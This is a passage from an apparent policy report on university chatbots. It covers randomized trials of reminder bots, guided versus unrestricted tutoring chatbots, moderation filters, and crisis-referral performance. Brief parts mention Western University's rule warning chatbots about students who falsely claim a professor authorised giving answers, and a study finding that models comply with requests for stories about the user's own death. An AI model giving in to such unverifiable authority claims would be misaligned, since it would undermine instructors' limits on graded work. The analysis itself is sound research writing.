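Some of Georgia State's gain came from students who would otherwise have enrolled at other colleges. Committed students who got Pounce were 1.3 points less likely to enroll at a two-year college. Their enrollment at any college rose by an estimated 1.4 points, with a range from slightly below zero to about 3. The trial is therefore better evidence that Pounce helped Georgia State keep its students than that it got more people into college.

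The software cost $7 to $15 per student a year. In an entering class of 3,500, a gain of 3.3 points is about 116 students, so at the higher price the software would cost about $450 for each additional student, not counting staff time.

### Students already enrolled

Georgia State and its research partners later tested the chatbot with enrolled students. Meyer and colleagues report that it helped students deal with registration holds and reapply for financial aid. Academica's *New study explores the use of chat bots to improve retention rates* describes a randomized trial with about 11,000 students that seems to be part of the same research. Plain reminders worked for specific tasks, such as paying an overdue balance or joining a support program for students with low grades, but the effect depended on how and when the university used the chatbot.

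*Conditions Under Which College Students Can Be Responsive to Text-Based Nudging* (Page, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) draws on these and similar experiments to propose three conditions under which such messages work best. The messages should come from a trusted source that students expect to hear from, go only to students whose circumstances make them relevant, and concern a well-defined, required and often urgent task. The paper offers these conditions as hypotheses for later studies to test.

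### Four years at Northridge

The longest trial followed 8,708 students who entered CSUN in 2018 and 2019. Of these, 4,361 were randomly assigned to CSUNny, the university's library-based chatbot, and 4,347 to a control group without it. About half of all the students were the first in their family to attend college, and 69 percent were eligible for a Pell Grant, the federal grant for students from low-income families. When CSUN extended the chatbot to most other students in March 2020, it left out the control group, which preserved the comparison.

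Mata and colleagues could evaluate only two of the roughly 30 campaigns that CSUN aimed at selected students in the first year. The data for most of the others, including reminders to apply for financial aid, were too hard to get. One of the two evaluated campaigns reminded students to register for classes. The other urged new students to sign up for Early Start, a summer program for those who need more preparation in mathematics or writing. The analysis covered 621 students for the first campaign and 1,263 for the second. Both figures include control students, who got no reminder from CSUNny.

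| Outcome | Without CSUNny | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered by August 16, after a first reminder | 31.5% | +34.1 points | 26 to 42 |
| Registered by September 15, after a second reminder | 97.7% | +2.2 points | 0.6 to 3.8 |
| Signed up for Early Start by June 7 | 11.9% | +11.5 points | 6 to 17 |
| Signed up for Early Start by June 22 | 20.4% | +20.2 points | 14 to 26 |
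| Enrolled in the eighth semester | 67.6% | +0.4 points | −1.6 to 2.4 |
| Graduated by the end of the fourth year | 19.0% | +0.5 points | −1.1 to 2.1 |
| Units earned by the eighth semester | 79.7 | −0.8 | −2.5 to 0.9 |
| Grade point average (GPA) by the eighth semester | 2.30 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.05 |

The first registration reminder had a very large effect, mostly on when students registered. A month later, nearly everyone in both groups had registered, and the remaining difference of 2.2 percentage points amounted to about six or seven students. Registering earlier can still help students if popular classes fill up.

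The Early Start reminders probably helped, but the size of their effect is less certain than the table suggests. Mata and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,263 students were in each group, but their published statistics imply that only about 290 had been assigned to CSUNny, when an even split would be about 630. Perhaps CSUN identified eligible students differently in the two groups. Adjusting for students' backgrounds also lowered the second estimate from 24.6 points to 20.2, a larger change than one would expect between randomly formed groups.

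The longer-term results are precise enough to rule out large benefits. The trial would very probably have detected a 3.3-percentage-point increase in eighth-semester enrollment from CSUNny, but it could easily have missed an increase of one point, or about 44 of the students assigned to the chatbot. Mata and colleagues also found no significant effect on enrollment or GPA among women, Hispanic students, students eligible for Pell Grants or first-generation students.

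No more than 4 percent of subscribers opted out in any year, most of them early in the autumn. Mata and colleagues take this as a sign that students valued the messages. This is weak evidence, because ignoring a text takes even less effort than opting out. Campaigns that invited a reply got one from about 5 percent of recipients on average, though about 45 percent replied to surveys asking whether they planned to return in the autumn.

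The study has since appeared in the *Journal of Postsecondary Student Success*, according to UMBC (2026), the university where Mata earned her doctorate.

### Chatbots for a single course

The two Georgia State courses, American Government and Principles of Microeconomics, were large and fully online, and students could work on their own schedule. The university chose them partly because many students had historically withdrawn or received a D or F. Between autumn 2021 and spring 2023, the trials included 1,568 students in Government and 915 in Microeconomics, all of whom had agreed to receive texts.

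Students assigned to the course chatbot received two or three scheduled texts a week. A Monday message listed the week's work and differed depending on whether the student had missed any assignments. Other texts offered encouragement from the teaching assistant or mentioned tutoring. In Government, students could also text "#quizme" for practice questions before an exam. The control group still received the instructors' email reminders and texts from Georgia State's general chatbot, so the trials measured what a course chatbot added to these.

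Students could text questions at any time. The chatbot answered from a library of approved answers and passed a question to the teaching assistant when its confidence in a match was low. Each day, the teaching assistant also checked all the automatic replies. During a pilot, the chatbot had often mistaken questions about coursework deadlines for questions about university deadlines, so the teaching assistant expanded the library before the trial. After the pilot, monitoring typically took less than two hours a week.

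This daily check came after students had seen the replies, but it could still help them. When one student wrote that she had been dropped from the course for not paying tuition, the chatbot sent a link to the student finance office. The teaching assistant then told her that the professor could give her access to the online textbook while she resolved the problem.

In the control group, 61 percent of students earned an A or a B. The chatbot raised that share by 4.4 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 7.9. But Meyer and colleagues tested eight outcomes, which made a positive result by luck more likely. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.09, meaning chance alone would produce a result this strong about 9 percent of the time. They still call the increase significant, although researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05.

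The share of students with an A or a B also wasn't among the main outcomes the researchers committed to before the trials. Those included the final numerical grade and the rate of failure or withdrawal, and the chatbot had no statistically significant effect on either. Another planned outcome was whether students handed in work on time, but Georgia State couldn't supply the data. The paper cites registrations for both courses in an education research registry. A separate registry entry, Mata, Meyer and Page (2024), in *Let's Chat*, already includes the findings, so it can't show what the researchers planned in advance.

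Meyer and colleagues published the paper in *Economics of Education Review* in 2026. It estimates gains of 4 percentage points in Government and 5 in Microeconomics in the share of students earning an A or a B. An earlier version, Meyer, Page and colleagues (2023), estimated gains of 5 and 6 points. The standard errors are 2 to 3 points, so this change matters less than the correction for multiple outcomes, which the earlier version didn't make.

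In Microeconomics, women assigned to the chatbot scored 7 points higher than women without it, while men showed no gain. This could be useful to economics departments, which often struggle to attract women. But in the 2023 version, the estimated gain in A and B grades in Government was 7 points for men and 2 for women, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. This evidence doesn't justify sending reminders only to women.

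### Why deadlines were easier to change than grades

A student who has forgotten to register can do so the same afternoon she gets a text. She knows what to do, the university can see whether she has done it, and one reminder may be enough. To raise her GPA, she would have to study differently for months, and a text about a deadline doesn't solve the problem if she is struggling because of long working hours or weak preparation in mathematics.

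Reminding students to complete a task can affect how many stay only if enough of them would otherwise miss it. In Northridge's registration campaign, the final difference was six or seven students, about 0.15 percent of the 4,361 assigned to the chatbot. Even if all of them had dropped out without the reminder, the trial couldn't have detected the effect on persistence. Pounce had more room to help because about 15 percent of committed students in the control group didn't enroll.

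The content of the messages probably mattered too. CSUN increasingly sent general messages to everyone, including holiday dates and information about campus services. These could be useful without meeting the conditions that Page and colleagues propose. In an interview quoted by Academica, Page said reminders help most when students understand what happens if they don't act. CSUN avoided mentioning negative consequences, which might have weakened some reminders, although students presumably knew they couldn't attend classes without registering.

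The course chatbots came closer to meeting the conditions. They divided a semester's work into weekly tasks and used the gradebook to identify missing assignments. In the control group, 5 percent of students attended tutoring, and the rate was about 2 percentage points higher among students assigned to a chatbot. But Meyer and colleagues attributed only about a tenth of the rise in A and B grades to tutoring. The chatbots didn't change students' grades in other courses or make them more likely to take another course in the subject the next term. The texts seem to have helped with the work they mentioned without changing how students studied in general.

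The results of the course trials and the Northridge trial are consistent. If a chatbot moved 4.4 percent of students from a C to a B in one of their five courses, average GPA for the term would rise by about 0.01, far too little for the Northridge trial to detect. A university that wants better grades in one difficult course therefore has some reason to try a course chatbot, but there is little reason to expect a general chatbot to raise graduation rates.

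### What the trials can't show about control

These trials mainly tested outgoing messages. Students assigned to the Microeconomics chatbot received about 44 texts on average and sent about one. Staff wrote most of what students read, and automatic answers came from approved libraries. None of the four main comparisons included a group that got the same reminders without being able to ask questions, so the trials can't show how much the answers contributed.

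The trials also didn't compare a library with a generative chatbot, or one escalation rule with another. A generative chatbot might answer more questions and make more mistakes, but the trials give no way to estimate either effect. Average grades would be a poor measure of harm. If wrong answers caused one student in 500 to lose a grant, the harm to those students would be serious, but the average would hardly change.

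The evidence comes from two universities, and Page helped conduct the research at both. All the chatbots used technology from Mainstay, formerly AdmitHub. University staff co-wrote the course and Northridge studies. Independent trials elsewhere would be more informative than another from the same partnership, though none of this makes the results wrong.

A trial of content control could randomly assign students to three versions of the same advising service:

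- an approved-answer library that passes unmatched questions to staff
- a generative chatbot that searches official pages and replies immediately
- the same generative chatbot with pre-delivery review

All three groups would receive identical reminders, so any difference would come from how the service answered questions. In the two groups that got immediate replies, a second random draw could assign half the students to a higher confidence threshold. This would show whether escalating more questions prevented enough errors to justify the wait and the staff time. Every group would have the same urgent procedure for possible emergencies.

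Graders who didn't know which version had produced an answer would check one randomly chosen question per student. They would record whether the answer was correct, whether it left out something important and how long the student waited. Unanswered questions would count as a separate outcome, because a library that answered only easy questions could otherwise look accurate. The researchers would also check whether students then took the right action, such as filing the correct aid form by the deadline, and record how many minutes staff spent on each question.

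The trial would need about 680 graded answers in each group to reliably distinguish an error rate of 15 percent from one of 10 percent. A large university could collect these in one term. Detecting a rise from 80 to 82 percent in the share of students who filed their aid forms on time would take about 6,000 students per group, probably from several universities. Rare, serious errors would still need a separate review.

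The TEACH ME trials, which run to 2027, should add to the evidence on course chatbots. Meyer and colleagues say their next studies will cover other subjects and course structures, and they are comparing chatbots across institutions that are organized differently to work out the costs. In-person classes would be a particularly useful test because students there already hear reminders from their instructor. But if new trials only compare a reminder chatbot with no chatbot, even in many more courses, universities will still have no trial of generative answers or of pre-delivery review.

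## Experiments on limits set for tutoring chatbots

The Georgia State course chatbots reminded students about their work but didn't teach the material. An instructor might tell a tutoring chatbot, which does teach it, to give hints before answers, keep to the course materials and refuse to do graded work. Some systems also let instructors change these rules themselves and read what students ask.

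### One equation, two sets of instructions

Suppose a student practicing algebra types, "Solve 2(x − 3) = 5x + 9. I keep getting −4." The correct answer is −5. She multiplied the x by 2 but forgot to multiply the 3.

If the system prompt says only to help the student solve the problem, the chatbot will probably write out the whole solution. It will expand the left side to 2x − 6, collect terms to get −15 = 3x, and finish with x = −5. The student can copy this without noticing her mistake.

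An instructor could instead put the solution and the common mistake into the prompt, and tell the model to give one hint at a time without revealing the answer. The chatbot might reply that the student's first step needs another look and ask what 2(x − 3) becomes when she multiplies it out. If she finds the −6, she can do the rest herself. Otherwise she needs a more specific hint, and eventually perhaps the step itself. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) reports no earlier study of whether restricted tutors' help changes when a student stays stuck.

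### A trial in Turkish classrooms

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) compared these two approaches in mathematics classes at a large high school in Turkey. Their working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practiced on their own and then took an exam without books or laptops.

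Only the practice period differed between classes. Some pupils had just their books and notes. Others also had an unrestricted chatbot based on GPT-4, whose prompt contained the problem and an instruction to help. The rest had a restricted version, whose prompt added correct solutions, common mistakes supplied by teachers, and an instruction to give hints instead of answers.

| | Books and notes only | Unrestricted chatbot | Restricted chatbot |
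|---|---|---|---|
| Average practice score | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Average exam score | 32% | 27% | 32% |
| Change in exam score (95% range) | – | −10 to −1 points | −3 to +2 points |

In practice sessions, pupils with the unrestricted chatbot scored 48 percent higher than pupils with only books and notes, and those with the restricted chatbot scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, pupils who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the books-and-notes group. The restricted chatbot avoided most or all of this harm, but it didn't produce better exam scores than books and notes.

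The hints may not fully explain the difference in results, because the restricted chatbot also had the correct solutions. When the researchers repeatedly asked the unrestricted chatbot for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51 percent of the time, so pupils could have done badly because it misled them. Bastani and colleagues think it more likely that pupils relied on it instead of working through the problems themselves. The most common message was "What is the answer?", and exam scores weren't clearly worse on problems where the chatbot tended to make logical errors, though there was a weak sign of harm from its arithmetic errors. Testing a third chatbot that had the correct solutions and was free to reveal them would have separated the two explanations.

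These were school pupils, and the model dates from 2023. A current model would make far fewer mistakes in school algebra, so it would mislead pupils less often. It would also give more dependable answers to pupils who wanted to skip the work. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference in learning between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, but both models are now old.

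Pupils misjudged the chatbots' effects. Those with the unrestricted chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the restricted one believed it had improved their exam performance. A university that relied on satisfaction surveys could easily keep using a chatbot that lowers grades.

### Physics lessons at Harvard

Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues got a more encouraging result that same autumn with 194 students in a Harvard physics course for life science majors. Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes how one group took a lesson with an AI tutor at home while the other had a class based on group work and an instructor's guidance. The groups swapped the following week.

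Students averaged 4.4 on the test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. In the preliminary analysis, they learned about twice as much with the AI as in class, which implies that they averaged about 2.8 beforehand. They also reported feeling more engaged and motivated with the AI tutor.

The team wrote instructions for the tutor for each lesson. According to KQED, the instructions were to encourage students to try a problem before revealing the answer. Kestin also gave the tutor the feedback notes he had prepared for the class. But no group used an unrestricted chatbot, so the trial can't show how much the limits contributed. The AI lesson also let students work at home and at their own pace, which might have helped by itself. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) notes that the gains were immediate. They don't show what students remembered at the end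 of the course.

A newer study suggests that an AI tutor may not need such elaborate preparation. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with people who taught one-to-one by video call, and found equivalent gains (defined as within a quarter of a standard deviation) on material for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. The AI tutors used two prompts, one for planning the lesson and one for teaching it. This study didn't vary the limits either.

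### Undergraduates with ordinary chatbots

Unrestricted answers do not always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont learned more with ordinary chatbots than without them. They gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. About half could use any AI tool, and the rest could use none.

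On a test taken immediately afterwards without AI, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. The test had only five questions, so the difference was about a third of a question per student. A week later the gap was 3.9 points, and the AI group also wrote better essays without help.

Most students who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations. About 9 percent had it do the work for them, and their advantage faded by the second session. That group probably had only about seven students, and they chose to use AI this way, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effects of delegating.

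The results in Turkey and at Middlebury probably differ in large part because students used the chatbots for different tasks. A pupil who asks for the answer to an equation skips the exercise that would have taught her to solve it, while a student who asks what carbon capture is still has to read and understand the reply. The students' ages and the newer model at Middlebury could also matter. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin that fits the first explanation. In it, software developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without it. An instructor therefore has a stronger reason to withhold answers to practice problems than to restrict explanations of a reading.

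### Explaining or only asking questions

In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) tested how much a tutor should explain when it withholds the full solution. The participants were students in an introductory programming course at a large American university in the autumn of 2025. A "direct" tutor gave brief explanations, while a "Socratic" one only asked guiding questions. Each had two versions, one of which could see the problem and the student's code. None of the four was supposed to give complete solutions.

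Students wrote one short program and corrected two others. One of the faulty programs added up the numbers around a cell in a grid, and failed near the edge because it tried to read cells that didn't exist. Afterwards the students had to find that error again and explain their correction.

| Tutor | Students | Rated help with tasks (out of 5) | Messages per problem | Explained the error fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
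| Direct, sees the task | 37 | 4.27 | 4.1 | 67% |
| Direct, doesn't see it | 32 | 4.16 | 4.7 | 61% |
| Socratic, sees the task | 30 | 3.53 | 5.1 | 48% |
| Socratic, doesn't see it | 33 | 4.12 | 11.1 | 50% |

The Socratic tutor that had access to the task got significantly lower ratings, perhaps because students found it more irritating to get only questions from a program that already had their code. The Socratic tutor without access took more than twice as many messages per problem as any other tutor, presumably because students had to supply the missing details as well as answer its questions.

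The difference in understanding is less certain. Overall, about 64 percent of students with a direct tutor explained the error fully, compared with 49 percent of those with a Socratic one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly 8 percent of the time. Many students dropped out after the random assignment or didn't qualify for the analysis, which could have made the groups less alike. The test covered only one error and took place minutes after the student had corrected it.

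Other studies give the Socratic approach more support. Eastwood and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tran and colleagues in which slower, Socratic conversations produced larger learning gains, particularly for students with less prior knowledge. Faster conversations helped more advanced students early on, but those students retained less. In a 2025 study by Ahmed and colleagues, experts had a higher opinion of Socratic hints than students did. The students found the hints less accurate and more time-consuming.

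Tutoring chatbots may work best when they combine direct feedback with prompts to reflect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues with 329 students. The odds that students revised their work were about three times as high after direct AI feedback as after reflective prompts alone. Feedback that combined the two led to more revision than either alone. Students can't learn from feedback they ignore, though revising their work doesn't guarantee that they learn from it.

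### When students go elsewhere

A tutoring chatbot's limits have no effect once a student opens another chatbot. In the experiment in Turkey, a teacher and a staff member watched each class to make sure that pupils didn't use other websites. The exam results for the restricted tutor therefore come from pupils who couldn't switch to another chatbot, whereas university students doing homework in their rooms can.

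In the programming trial, 20 of the 132 students (15 percent) said they had used another chatbot. The share was 23 percent among students using the Socratic tutor that saw the task and between 9 and 15 percent among those using the other tutors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of these 20 students said they hadn't got enough guidance. Four complained of going in circles.

The true share is probably higher than 15 percent. Eastwood and colleagues left out students who never used the tutor they were given, and some of them may have gone straight to another chatbot. The students were also earning extra credit in a study that told them to use the tutor, which gave them a reason to keep using it and perhaps not to admit it if they switched.

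Many students want AI to give them answers. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* cites a 2025 survey of college students in science and technology in which 54 percent used AI to support their own reasoning and 46 percent used it as a shortcut. When a university licenses a general assistant for the whole campus, students can use that instead of a restricted tutor. The tutor there has to be useful enough that students choose it, which is a reason to let it explain a step after a few hints have failed.

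### Letting instructors set the limits

A campus-wide rule can't specify how many hints to give for each problem, so several systems let the instructor decide. *Tutor, Not Solver* (2026) describes CodeHelp, a tutor for first-year computing courses that has settings for instructors and shows them students' requests for help. According to *Integrating AI Tutors in a Programming Course* (2024), CodeHelp answers only programming questions and sends the language model several requests, each with its own prompt, to keep complete solutions out of its replies.

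The framework behind Harvard's physics tutor is easy to adapt, and a mathematics instructor planned to use a version in multivariable calculus in autumn 2024. Harvard also reported plans to pilot similar chatbots in a handful of large introductory courses that term.

Instructors are in the best position to enforce the rule on graded work, because they know which problems are graded. Western University warns its chatbots about users who claim, "My professor said you should give me the answer." A model can't check this claim, but an instructor who controls the settings could release the answers after the deadline. Some limits also work better outside the prompt. Contractor and Reyes mention a mathematics platform that makes the AI tutor available only after a student has attempted the problem, so students can't get help sooner by rewording their messages. However, a student could still enter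 a random number as an attempt.

Keeping a tutor to the course materials can make its replies worse. Levonian, Henkel and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Safe and Relevant Generative Chats for Math Learning*, used RAG with a mathematics textbook to answer 51 questions that students had posted online. Nine educators and designers of educational technology ranked the replies. In 64 percent of comparisons, they preferred replies written when the model was told to use the retrieved textbook passage only if it was relevant over those written when it had to refer to the passage. Only a third of the retrieved passages were even partly relevant to the question, although about 70 percent were on the right topic.

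The judges weren't students, and the study didn't measure learning. Still, a tutor that must use the textbook will sometimes include an unhelpful passage in its reply. An instructor who wants the tutor to use her notation and methods would do better to add her own worked examples, so that the search can find relevant material.

### Screening and reviewing messages

To stay on the subject, a tutoring chatbot must also deal with unrelated messages. Levonian and colleagues built a filter for Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp that mainly serves low-income middle-school pupils in four West and East African countries. They tested the filter in a short conversation run by GPT-3.5 about the idea that practice improves ability.

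The filter checks both the pupil's messages and the model's replies. It looks for unambiguous curse words from a list, then uses an OpenAI program to score each message from 0 to 1 in categories such as harassment, sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. The team chose the score that triggers the filter in each category based on an earlier test in which seventeen educators and designers tried to provoke bad conversations.

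The system removes messages scored as low risk, such as ordinary insults, from the text that the model receives and asks the pupil to continue more appropriately. It treats possible self-harm, threats and sexual content involving minors as high risk. In these cases, it ends the conversation, tells the pupil that a real person needs to look at it, and emails an internal team.

The team tried this first with 109 pupils in six classrooms, then with the public:

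| | Classroom test, December 2023 | Public release, February to May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 109 | 8,168 |
| Conversations | 252 | 8,755 |
| Flagged messages | None | Fewer than 8 in 10,000 from pupils |
| High-risk flags | None | One, which was really low risk |
| Objectionable replies from the model | None found | None found |

The researchers also read 100 randomly chosen classroom conversations and found nothing that the filter had missed, though the true rate of misses could still be as high as about 3 percent. They then looked at conversations from the public release that had come close to triggering the filter. Forty contained a message that required caution or correction, and the model responded properly in 37. In the other three, it ignored the problem or equivocated.

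These results are reassuring about rude messages in a short conversation that the program leads. A university student who asks a tutor her own questions for an hour has many more ways to take it off course. The public release produced no serious disclosure, so the trial couldn't test the procedure for handling one. The filter also doesn't check mathematics, so it would pass a reply that gave the area of a circle as 2πr, an error that could harm a student more than a curse word.

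*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British trial with 165 secondary-school pupils, in which human tutors reviewed an AI's messages during live tutoring before pupils saw them. The tutors approved more than 76 percent of the messages unchanged or after editing one or two characters. Pupils who received the reviewed messages did at least as well as those who had a human tutor. The trial doesn't show how they would have done with the AI alone, because tutors could correct or replace the other messages. The review also required a tutor to be present throughout.

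### Whether instructors should read the chats

Most courses can't review every message, but an instructor could read some of them afterwards and correct the tutor's mistakes and her own. If she typed a wrong solution into the prompt, the tutor would steer every student toward it, and she might notice only by reading the chats. If 20 students had made the same mistake with brackets, she could go over it in the next class. She could also contact a student who had sent 40 messages about one problem.

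The main objection to instructors reading students' questions is that students may ask less freely. The instructor also grades them, and a student in the tenth week might not want her professor to know that she still can't multiply out a bracket. *Iris* (2024) investigated whether students feel more comfortable asking a programming chatbot than a human tutor or their professor. Any such advantage would probably shrink if the professor read the questions. Some students would switch to an outside chatbot, where nobody at the university could correct a wrong answer.

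None of the experiments above compared students who knew their instructor could read their chats with students who knew the instructor couldn't. A university could make this comparison by varying instructor access between sections of a large course, telling students which rule applied, and measuring how many questions they asked and how basic the questions were.

Until somebody does, the safer choice is to show instructors questions grouped by problem, without names, and to allow access to a named student's chats only for reasons the university has published. This keeps most of the teaching value. But in a class of twelve, an instructor may recognize a student from her code or phrasing, so removing names protects her much less than it would in a class of 600. Students also need to know the rule before they start. Western University has its chatbots explain that conversations may be logged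 "for quality and improvement purposes", but students can't tell from this whether their own instructors will read them.

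## How chatbots handle distress, harassment and other disclosures

Late one evening, a student stuck on a statistics problem types to her tutoring chatbot, "I can't do this any more." She may mean the problem, her degree or her life. If she is in danger, the university should immediately give her the right contact and make sure that a person at the university finds out. Software can provide the contact at any hour, but an alert helps only if somebody is there to act on it.

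### Noticing what she means

A filter that looks for alarming words would miss her message, because it contains none. A chatbot with an approved-answer library might match it to an entry about withdrawing from a course and send her a form. A language model has a better chance of understanding it, because it can consider the last hour of conversation.

Recent tests suggest that models handle open statements about suicide much better than hints. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on a test by the Seattle company Mpathic, for which 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. Six major models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* describes a study by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, which simulated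 more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants. Chatbots now consistently point users toward help in an obvious crisis, but they often comply with requests for a story about the user's own death. If a student made that request to a chatbot for a creative writing course, it would look like homework.

When a student's message is unclear, the chatbot can ask whether she is talking about the course or thinking of harming herself, and give her a crisis line number in the same reply. In Times Higher Education, Cowling and Crawford argue that universities shouldn't use generative AI for crisis triage, which means judging how urgently someone needs help. Giving the number right away respects that limit, because she gets it whatever she answers.

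### What Western tells its chatbots to do

Western University's chatbot guidelines have separate rules for four kinds of trouble. The university also has a web page for students in crisis, Western University's *Crisis Contact Information*, which lists help that the guidelines leave out:

| Situation | Chatbot guidelines | Further help on the crisis page |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, suicide or severe distress | Respond with empathy, don't attempt therapy, and list Student Health Services, the student helpline Good2Talk, a national crisis line, and 911 for immediate danger | 9-8-8 by call or text; Good2Talk by text or online; local crisis services by phone and in person |
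| Discrimination or harassment | Don't minimize or question the account; explain reporting options and support; refer to Equity & Human Rights Services | A 24-hour line for gender-based violence; a sexual assault treatment program, also staffed around the clock |
| Grief, stress or relationship trouble | Show compassion and suggest campus counselling, without attempting to counsel | Good2Talk, a confidential support line for students |
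| Immediate danger | Tell the user to call 911, and don't try to manage the emergency | Campus special constables |

The national crisis line in the guidelines is out of date. Canada's national number has been 9-8-8 since November 30, 2023, and Government of Canada's *9-8-8* (2023) says it takes calls and texts at all hours. The guidelines took effect more than two years later but give an older ten-digit number under the name Crisis Services Canada. The telecommunications regulator CRTC (2022) listed that number as Talk Suicide Canada's, and CTV News' *Years in the works, Canada's new 988 suicide crisis line* reports that 9-8-8 replaced it. The organization behind the old line now operates as 9-8-8, according to suicide.ca's *Canada implements 988 as new federal suicide prevention phone line*. Calls to the old number may still get through, but a student in crisis shouldn't have to rely on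 that. Western's crisis page has the new number, so the correction was made there but not in the chatbot guidelines.

The Good2Talk phone number in the guidelines is current, according to CIOC's *Good2Talk*, a directory entry updated in March 2026. However, the guidelines give only that number, and texting is probably faster. Good2Talk reports an average wait of about ten minutes to reach a professional counsellor by phone and about five minutes to reach a volunteer crisis responder by text or online chat. Responders answer high-risk texts in under a minute on average. A student who is already typing to a chatbot may also find it easier to text than to call.

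The guidelines instruct the model to offer contact with a person whenever a user seems distressed, but their standard sentence for this gives the email address of the AI Resource Centre, the office that looks after chatbots. A model that followed every rule could therefore give a suicidal student three crisis services and then suggest that she email this office.

None of the rules makes the chatbot alert anyone at the university. This is defensible for a general question-and-answer tool, because the student may be anonymous. The chatbot also has no access to earlier conversations, so it can't connect hints of suicide that a student makes on three different nights. Western's chatbots are set up to give contacts and leave it to the student to tell a person.

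### Harassment and immigration status

Suppose the student instead tells the statistics tutor that a teaching assistant keeps texting her about her body. Western's rule against questioning her account is good because a chatbot can't investigate, and a skeptical reply could stop her from telling anyone else. But the only office listed in the rule is probably closed in the evening. If she had just been assaulted, the 24-hour line on the crisis page would be much more useful.

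A chatbot may need to alert staff without a student's agreement when her life may be in immediate danger, but a student who reports harassment usually has good reasons to choose who hears about it. Some tutoring systems let instructors read the chats, so a complaint about a teaching assistant could reach him or a professor who is his friend. The chatbot should tell the student who can read the conversation before she names anyone, then refer her to the reporting office and a confidential service. The law partly determines whether the university must act on what she has already typed.

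Disclosures of immigration status call for even more restraint in flagging, because a flag creates a record as well as an alert. Gizmodo's *Monitoring Students’ Chatbot Conversations Is Big Business Now* cites a study in which 6 percent of educators said that immigration authorities had contacted them because of student activity picked up by monitoring software. The evidence is from American schools, where such software runs on pupils' laptops, and it relies on educators' own reports. Still, a university has little to gain from flagging a student who mentions that she has no visa. The chatbot can give her the contact details of the office that helps undocumented students and let her decide whether to contact it.

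### Recognition without a full referral

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, TIME, October 9, 2026) reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. The article is based on *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study in which clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, a language model drafted a list of what a good reply should do, and a clinician revised the list and weighted each item by importance. The researchers then ran 25 models through every conversation three times, and three language models judged each item by majority vote. At least one of the judges, Llama 4 Maverick, was also among the 25 models tested, and it got the lowest score. In a check on 75 conversations, the judges agreed with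 clinicians more closely than the clinicians agreed with each other.

The median model earned 71 percent of the weighted points and the best earned 88 percent. Models did very well at avoiding harmful content and moralizing. They were much weaker at calming the situation, where the median model met 46 percent of the requirements. When a model met every requirement for recognizing the crisis, it still missed at least one requirement about resources, such as naming a particular crisis service, in 35.3 percent of conversations.

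Most of the failures behind the 35.3 percent figure were incomplete or generic referrals. Rein and colleagues examined a random 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5 percent offered some route to human help. Applied to the full 35.3 percent, the remaining 5.5 percent amounts to about 2 percent of the conversations in which the model fully recognized the crisis. UA.News misread the figure when it reported, in *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, that chatbots failed to direct people to help in 35 percent of test dialogues. Incomplete or generic referrals can still matter on a campus, where "contact your counseling service" is much less helpful at midnight than a number that somebody will answer. Santa Monica College's chatbot did worse when it left out the campus counseling center altogether.

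Some of the failures arose because the judges scored only the last reply in longer conversations. In 21 percent of the longer conversations among the 200, the model had given a way to get help in an earlier reply but left it out of the last one. A student could scroll up to find it, but it would be better to keep it on the screen.

Three further results are useful to universities:

- Models did no better when the user was planning or carrying out self-harm than when she was only thinking about it.
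- One model returned nothing at all in 7.5 percent of conversations. This happened in about a third of those in which the user's agitation was escalating, but in less than 1 percent of those about planning suicide.
- The top-scoring model also wrote the longest replies, with a median of 747 words. When the researchers adjusted for length, it fell from first place to seventh. Few students in crisis would read 747 words on a phone.

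The conversations are simulations, the resources are American, and the models had only a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant. A university's system prompt would normally list local contacts, which should improve referrals if the list is right, but it can't help when the model returns nothing.

A more dependable design uses separate software to show the contact details instead of relying on the model to write them. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this design in Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the paper's six authors. The software reads the user's messages and, if it detects a risk of suicide or self-harm, shows a banner with crisis resources, whatever the chatbot writes. A university could do the same with a short text approved by staff. If a phone number changed, staff would only have to correct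 it in one place, and the banner would appear even if the chatbot's reply was blank.

### Eighteen real crises and 200 false flags

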